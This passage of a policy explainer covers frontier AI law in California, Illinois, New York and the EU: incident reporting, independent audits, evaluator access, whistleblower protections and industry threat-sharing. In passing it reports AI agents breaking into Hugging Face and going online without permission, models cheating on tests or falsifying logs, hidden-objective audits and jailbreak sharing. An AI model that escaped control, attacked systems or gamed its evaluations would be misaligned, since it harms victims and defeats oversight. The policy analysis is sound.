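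Because the proposal uses the word "could", it would cover near misses as well as completed break-ins. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably Anthropic's three cases. It fits DseWiki poorly, since the agents mostly wrote on public pages, and it would not treat a break-in at the developer itself as a serious incident. The published wording also requires developers to monitor for such conduct but does not state that they must report what they find. Unless the amendment adds that requirement, a company could detect an escape without telling the state.

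Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticized OpenAI, welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, observing that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both may be right, and a company's motives do not determine whether an amendment is good.

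### Cost, secrecy and honest testing

A broader duty would be more burdensome. Models often cheat in minor ways during tests, so a rule that covered every surprise could overwhelm a small state office with reports. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by letting companies report most events periodically. Even in serious cases, a company could first send a brief notice and write the full report once it had the problem under control.

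Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an incident report may describe trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. Publishing such a report immediately could help attackers. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on confidentiality, but they also want states to pass information to federal agencies, allied governments and companies that may be vulnerable to the same flaws. Sharing a report more widely makes it more useful but also increases the risk of a leak.

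The most serious objection is that reporting duties could discourage honest testing. OpenAI had turned off its safeguards to find out what its models could do at their most dangerous. If a company had to report every bad result and might then be investigated, it might run easier tests or avoid looking through old logs. That would be a loss, because Anthropic's search uncovered three breaches that apparently no law had required it to look for. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate some of the information they submit, so that they are not punished for finding problems. That protection suits near misses better than break-ins, where the victim needs to know who was responsible.

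None of these proposals appears to have become law. OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web cited a Politico report that the changes might not pass. When Mission Local examined the law's gaps in September, it mentioned no amendment. New York and Illinois will start in January 2027 with the same four categories as California.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only how the act defines the models and developers it applies to, so the legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident without a recommendation from the review.

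## Who checks what developers say about themselves?

No US state yet requires an outsider to check a frontier developer's claims. Illinois will be the first: from January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. In the EU, companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have agreed to let outsiders test their most capable models, with two exceptions.

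### Evaluations, audits and certification

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set level. An evaluator tests the model and reports the score. An auditor checks the company's records to see whether staff ran the test before release and whether the people who could stop the release saw the result. A certifier examines the auditor's expertise, methods and ties to the company.

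A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. If its framework sets the danger level too high, for example, it can release a dangerous model and still pass an audit.

| Scheme | What it checks | Is it mandatory? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a developer follows its framework and disclosure duties | Yes, for large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
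| California AB 1405 | Auditors' registration and ethics | Auditors must register; developers need not hire one | January 1, 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Expertise and independence of verification organizations | No, for auditors and developers alike | State criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The model itself | For signatories of the safety chapter, with two exceptions | In use since 2025 |
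| US government testing | The model itself | No | In use |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company's work from the inside | No | Promised in September 2026 |

### The Illinois audit

The duty applies from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly required developers to hire an auditor each year but set no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

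The audit covers only the section of the act that requires a company to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, summarize the risks of internal use and avoid misleading statements. Incident reporting comes under a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company told the state about every critical safety incident. The audit will still cover some incident handling, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

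Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) places the act in a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That description fits the act's checks on a company's conduct better than its checks on the model, because the auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the framework's commitments are sufficient.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence for a finding that the developer later disputed.

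In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The report lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor signs it.

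Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as for its other documents. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through a lawsuit.

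A large developer that skips the audit risks the same fines as for other violations of the act. An unfavorable report carries no penalty of its own, but a published list of deviations from the framework would help the attorney general bring a case. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a state designation for *independent verification organizations*, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for the designation. The agency must at least consider whether an organization can assess risks and explain its methods, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts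 of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization for reasons such as a misleading application or a cybersecurity lapse. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

Developers do not have to use these organizations, though earlier versions of the bill gave them a strong reason to. In one version, a developer with a certified model would have had a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. The change protects injured people, because a company could otherwise have looked for a lenient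 certifier to shield it from claims. It also leaves developers with much less reason to use these organizations.

AB 1405 makes registration mandatory for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry. Auditors must give the registry their contact details, certifications and standard procedures, including the standards they apply. The act does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it, so registration is weaker evidence of quality than a designation under SB 813.

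Registered auditors must follow rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment.
- They may not audit systems, controls or assessments that they designed or operated for the company.
- They may not assign a person who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months.
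- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

A group that helped write a developer's framework, as SaferAI did for G42, probably could not audit that framework in California. Illinois has no express rule against it. The California legislature softened its rule on auditors working for the companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, but under the final text they can join the company as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's ethical standards instead of these rules.

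Auditors must also disclose what they did not assess and where they lacked access or evidence. But they deliver the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Neither law requires frontier developers in California to have their SB 53 frameworks audited.

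### External evaluation in the EU

The European rules focus more on checking models than on checking developers' documents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories of its safety chapter to have qualified, independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests.

A company can skip this step if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also not create a materially different way of causing harm or have known features that would make it materially riskier. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. An older model that no outsider tested can therefore serve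 as the reference, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption usually won't cover a model that advances the frontier, because such a model will usually score higher than its predecessors.

The other exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must also account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but the company itself decides how much the missing test should count.

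Under the Code, evaluators should also get enough computing power and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get access to the model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of the tests without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a later model to pass the same tests.

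Access to a model's activations could partly overcome the limits of behavioral tests. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objectives. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did substantially better than a team denied access to data. Seth and Sankarapu judge SB 53 more harshly than the EU's rules, whose assumptions they think evaluators could partly verify if companies gave them structured access.

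### The AI Office's difficulty in getting access

The AI Office could also test models itself, but in spring 2026 it depended on companies to give it access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. Talks with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, were moving more slowly. After four or five meetings with Anthropic, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the talks were not at a stage where he could speculate about access, and he would not say whether the Commission had asked for it.

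Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected partners, and giving a regulator a copy or connection would have created another way for outsiders to reach a model skilled at hacking. When journalists asked Regnier how the Commission would secure such access, he gave no specifics.

Among public authorities, only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, although it has no AI regulation to enforce. Its staff may be part of the reason, since companies gain more from testers who can find flaws they missed. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter made a similar point in a 2025 statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, noting that the British institute pays unusually well for a government body and has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

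The enforcement powers the Commission gained in August 2026 include access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission no longer has to rely only on developers' voluntary cooperation, but it still needs people who can test the models.

### Voluntary testing and embedded evaluators

In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test models before release with developers' permission. Developers can decline either kind of test. Voluntary tests would not replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts a federal alternative only if that alternative requires incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to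 the state's own.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see how it uses unreleased models and might notice warnings like those OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face. Their value will depend on whether they are allowed to examine and report more than the outside reviewers of that attack could.

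California could enforce the promise if the companies wrote it into their frontier AI frameworks. Outside the frameworks it is much harder to enforce, and so is the provision for an external auditor in the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. State representative Doug Fiefia told a panel on December 1 that Utah lawmakers were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent such conflicts of interest without expanding government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

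Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But a developer can still hire a different auditor after an unfavorable report. The act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve or require an official to approve the choice of auditor. California's bans on auditing one's own work and on job talks during an audit address more conflicts of interest, but they apply only when an audit takes place.

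Publishing audit reports may do more than either set of rules. If an auditor approved a company shortly before a serious failure, outsiders could see from the report what the auditor had checked, and the auditor's reputation would suffer. This works only if the redactions leave enough to read. Illinois could also choose the auditors itself and pay them from the fees it already charges large developers, although it would then need staff who could choose well.

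### Few auditors and no agreed standard

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Some of the best candidates for this work will come from the developers, as they did for the British institute. California's 12-month rule would temporarily bar many of them from auditing their former employers.

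California's criteria for verification organizations are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, and its registry of those organizations may open a year later. So developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without a state list of qualified ones.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The statutes partly support his point. The Illinois statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any for AI, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

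The lack of a standard is a bigger problem for certifying that a model is safe than for checking whether a company kept its promises. If a company promised to test every model before release, an auditor can look for the test records. But a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is as hard for an auditor to check as for a prosecutor to enforce.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how an audit could help even when a promise is unclear. The Midas Project had only OpenAI's public documents, while an auditor could have examined the internal evidence about the model's autonomy and decided whether the missing safeguards were a material deviation. A court might still have disagreed, but the public would have had a signed opinion from someone who had seen the evidence and did not work for OpenAI.

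## How are employees protected when they report dangers?

California protects every employee of a frontier developer who reports that the company has broken the law. It also protects a smaller group, mainly safety staff, who report a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law. Contractors get neither protection, and SB 53 does not cover warnings to the public. A broader federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026, but this does little for staff who work outside the EU.

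### Why ordinary whistleblower law leaves a gap

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect workers who report illegal conduct. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, requires an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the employer violated a law. An AI researcher who believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon often can't meet this requirement, because few laws limit a model's capabilities.

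The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has a broader standard, covering reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it protects only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Congress has protected private-sector workers mostly one field at a time, often after a scandal. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting fraud at Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis.

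A company can also use contracts to keep people quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize it. He refused, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in already earned equity by doing so. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit agreements. Whistleblower law gave him little help because he wanted to warn about future risks rather than report a crime.

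In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected that their confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Who is protected in California

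California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by barring frontier developers from retaliating against a *covered employee* who reports a violation of the act's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to involve breaking the law.

A covered employee is one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It isn't clear how many people this includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out a broad and a narrow reading. On the broad reading, anyone who works on information security could be covered, because the labor provisions define a critical safety incident to include a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. (The separate definition for companies' incident reports requires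 death or injury.) On the narrow reading, only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk are covered.

Even the broad reading probably leaves out many engineers. An engineer who works on making training faster may be the first to notice a model falsifying its logs, but noticing a risk doesn't make them responsible for it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, consider the protections inadequate as written but think the state could improve them considerably by how it interprets them.

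Employees outside this group are still protected by section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves. If a large developer skips a safety test it promised in its framework, any employee who learns of it can report the violation. But if the company runs the test, applies its own lenient threshold and releases a model that an engineer thinks is dangerous, it may not have broken any law. The engineer can then safely go to the attorney general only if she is a covered employee.

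| Person working for a large developer in California | Reports a violation of SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who assesses catastrophic risks | Protected | Protected |
| Information security engineer | Protected | Protected on the broad reading |
| Engineer with no responsibility for safety or security | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Independent contractor who tests models | Not protected | Not protected |

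Contractors are the largest omission from the act's protections. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Developers commonly use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing). LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat him as an employee. The act does not protect an outside evaluation firm that reports its client.

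### Which dangers count

A covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, even if she turns out to be wrong. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be serious enough. Few researchers could estimate the number of casualties from a risk that has never materialized, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

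On a plain reading, the $1 billion alternative helps less than it seems to, because the employee must report a danger to "public health or safety". A model that might steal $2 billion without endangering anyone could pose a catastrophic risk and still not qualify. LawAI also points out that a human-directed cyberattack or theft is generally outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however large it is.

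Employees can report some dangers that the act's transparency rules don't cover, because the labor provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, not only frontier models. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard the standard would be to apply. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission. If a team member responsible for such risks had gone to the attorney general then, she would probably have counted as a covered employee. But she would have needed reasonable cause to connect what she saw with mass casualties or an enormous loss, and agents leaving notes on a message board would have been weak evidence of that. She would have been safer if she could show that OpenAI was ignoring a commitment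 in its framework, because she could then have reported a violation.

Protection for reports of violations may prove the more useful part of the law. LawAI notes that employees can now tell the authorities when a developer misrepresents its compliance with its framework or fails to report a critical safety incident. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an employee who had seen OpenAI's internal evidence about the model's autonomy and reasonably believed the company was misdescribing it could have taken that evidence to the attorney general.

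### Whom an employee may tell

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can report to the government without first complaining to the company, and they can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress.

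The list does not include Cal OES, which receives companies' incident reports. Section 1102.5 covers employees who report a violation of law to any government agency, including Cal OES, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. The attorney general may pass an employee's report on to Cal OES, other agencies, the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene in such a danger if the company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee could therefore be fully protected by law for making a report that nobody has the power to act on. The act also doesn't require officials to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, although employees' reports are exempt from the public records law.

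The list also omits journalists and the public. The act's text contains no protection for employees who warn the public, even in an emergency, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it does.

SB 53 places only limited restrictions on exit agreements. A developer cannot use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general or the other listed recipients. But the act does not forbid contracts that stop the same person from criticizing the company in the press, which was Kokotajlo's main concern. The act also refers only to "an employee", so how far it protects former employees is uncertain. Other laws may restrict such contracts.

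### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and its response, so in practice it needs a way to write to someone without knowing their name.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This may be the most valuable part of the channel, because a manager who wants to ignore a warning must expect the board to read it within three months, and directors who have read it will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

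LawAI points out that a company can often guess who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a small safety team can use the channel, and that the act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the author. It also notes that the act doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could let its in-house lawyers run the process, even though their duty is to the company, not the employee.

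An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports a vague but sincere worry, and her manager works out who she is and demotes her, she may have no claim under the act even though she used the channel properly.

### Proving retaliation

An employee who loses her job after making a report rarely has written proof that the report was the reason. SB 53 therefore divides the burden of proof. The employee must first show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons.

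She can also ask a court for an order that blocks the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The state's penalty is small for a large developer. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation under the Labor Code, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the act's transparency rules. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, particularly if she lost valuable shares along with her job, but she has to be willing to sue a former employer when only a few companies do this work.

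### New York and Illinois

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than SB 53 in two ways. According to LawAI, it extends to contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person might be seriously harmed.

Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has offered similar protection outside SB 315 since January 2025. It covers employees who believe in good faith that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the practice is illegal. From January 2027, the two states' general whistleblower laws will also cover reports of violations of their AI laws. These general laws do not require an anonymous channel like California's, with monthly updates and quarterly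 reports to directors.

An employee's protection normally depends on the law of the state where she works. The broader New York standard is therefore of little use to a safety researcher in San Francisco, even if her company has to comply with the RAISE Act.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. The bill, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would apply one standard across the country. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. A hospital employee who reported a dangerous diagnostic system could qualify, as could a researcher at OpenAI.

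The bill protects reports about:

- violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The last item covers weak protection of model weights before anyone has stolen them. The second has no casualty threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues consider a major advantage over SB 53. They add that courts have not read "substantial and specific danger" in existing federal law as requiring a catastrophe. They describe the bill as protecting reports of danger, but its wording is somewhat narrower. The employee must reasonably believe that someone has failed to respond properly, so a company that had just found a serious flaw and was working hard to fix it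 could argue that there was nothing to report.

The bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a suitable person inside the company. As in California, it would not protect disclosures to the press.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. A researcher on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would be owed $600,000 in back pay, which the bill would double to $1.2 million before interest. Employers could not make workers give up these rights by contract, or force them into private arbitration first. Arbitration usually keeps both the dispute and the evidence out of public view.

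Workers could misunderstand the deadlines and file too late. They would have up to six years to sue in some cases, but they would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill borrows its procedure from an aviation law that normally allows only 90 days. Whistleblowers also would not get a reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud. A reward could matter to a researcher whose shares are worth millions and who doubts she would find another job in the field.

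The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged Cassidy to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The 2025 bill already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. One of the broader House bills on AI also contains whistleblower protections.

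Neither route had succeeded by November. A motion to begin debating the defense bill failed in the Senate on July 14, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but Legal 500 reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still proposing additions to the final defense bill that month. If the protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their supporters will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which need not hurt the whistleblower bill because it has sponsors from both parties.

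### The European route

The AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report in any official EU language and remain anonymous, even while the office sends them questions and updates through the tool. Reports were confidential from the start, but people whose employers found out had no dedicated legal protection until August 2, 2026, when the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive began to apply to breaches of the AI Act.

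The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a whistleblower's report. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for family members a weakness, because in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI.

Whistleblowers in the EU may go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had other, justified reasons.

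Like section 1102.5, the Directive concerns breaches of law, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who reasonably believes that her company is releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can therefore often report the danger as a breach. This is harder for American employees because the state laws mostly require a company to describe its safeguards and keep its promises.

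The Directive's main limit is geographical, because it works through the national laws and courts of EU member states. Someone in a company's Paris or Dublin office can use them, but most researchers at the leading American developers work in the United States, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if her employer then fires her, she must rely mainly on American law. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients to whom it protects disclosures.

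### Evidence of use

No figures are public on how many people have used California's protections. The attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' reports every year, starting January 1, 2027. Companies do not have to publish how many reports they receive through their internal channels. Figures for the European tool also appear to be unavailable. No court ruling on SB 53's retaliation provisions appears to be public as of early December 2026.

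Outsiders also know little about how companies' own policies work. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the dispute over its exit agreements. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but does not require them to publish their internal procedures. Even with a published policy, outsiders would not know whether employees trust it.

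A recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a firing was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her concerns played no part in the decision and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof was designed for disputes like this, but the act might not have applied. Harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk, so to be protected, she would probably have needed to report a violation of law.

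Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the best-known insider warning of 2026 when he announced his resignation on X in September, without using any of these channels. One of his reasons, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), was that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. In *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, Blackburn (2026), a Republican senator from Tennessee and one of the whistleblower bill's sponsors, quotes his prediction that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything". The senator used the resignation to argue that Congress must act.

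SB 53 would have given Coxon little protection, because he addressed the public and the statements that Reuters and Blackburn quote are predictions about the technology rather than evidence of a violation or a specific danger at Anthropic. But his post drew attention in the Senate within days, while senators were already negotiating an AI safety bill. If he had sent the same warning to California's attorney general, it would have been exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general would have had no clear power to act on it.

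## How do AI companies coordinate on safety, and what does competition law allow?

AI companies coordinate on safety in three main ways. They tell each other about threats and vulnerabilities, they adopt common commitments, and since September 2026 several of their leaders have called for slowing development together. No formal agreement on pace appears to be public as of early December 2026. Under American competition law, sharing technical details of a threat carries little legal risk, but rivals that agree to delay their products may break the law even if they have good reasons.

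### Sharing information about threats

The main channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information covered by an agreement that its members signed in March 2025:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards);
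- threats to models, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in developing weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

If Google finds a jailbreak that might work on other companies' models, it can share the jailbreak with the other five members so they can test their own models before an attacker does. The agreement is voluntary.

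The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and made their models safer as a result. It says the Forum also used the material to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. But the update gives no figures and no example of a company fixing a flaw because of a warning, so outsiders have to take these results on trust.

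The best-known use of the channel protects the companies' profits as well as the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to train cheap imitations on the outputs of American models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials have estimated that this practice, called adversarial distillation, costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The Forum's director also made a safety argument, telling a House subcommittee in June 2026 that copying transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

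The channel covers only six companies. xAI, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Chinese developers are not members, though the Forum plans to try sharing information with some non-members. A company also can't warn others about a danger it has not recognized, as when OpenAI at first missed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Developers also brief governments. At the start of December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies then publicly supported the government's advice to adopt stronger encryption. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some encryption, though nobody could use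 it in practice. The state incident-reporting laws probably would not have required a report, because the discovery had injured nobody and apparently involved no deception by a model.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer legal protection for this kind of exchange. Meserole asked for guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to disclose information that companies give it in confidence.

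### Common commitments, from Seoul to the White House

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had done so and six had not. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Outsiders cannot tell how many have kept that promise, because many of the thresholds are too vague to determine when a model has crossed one.

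The White House has since organized two voluntary arrangements of its own. The first is a framework for government review of the most capable models before release. Axios' *Scoop* reported that officials showed companies the final version in early August 2026 but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies are working largely from memory. Axios' sources said that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, such as the one at Hugging Face. They also said that it does not make clear which models count as frontier models or who reviews them.

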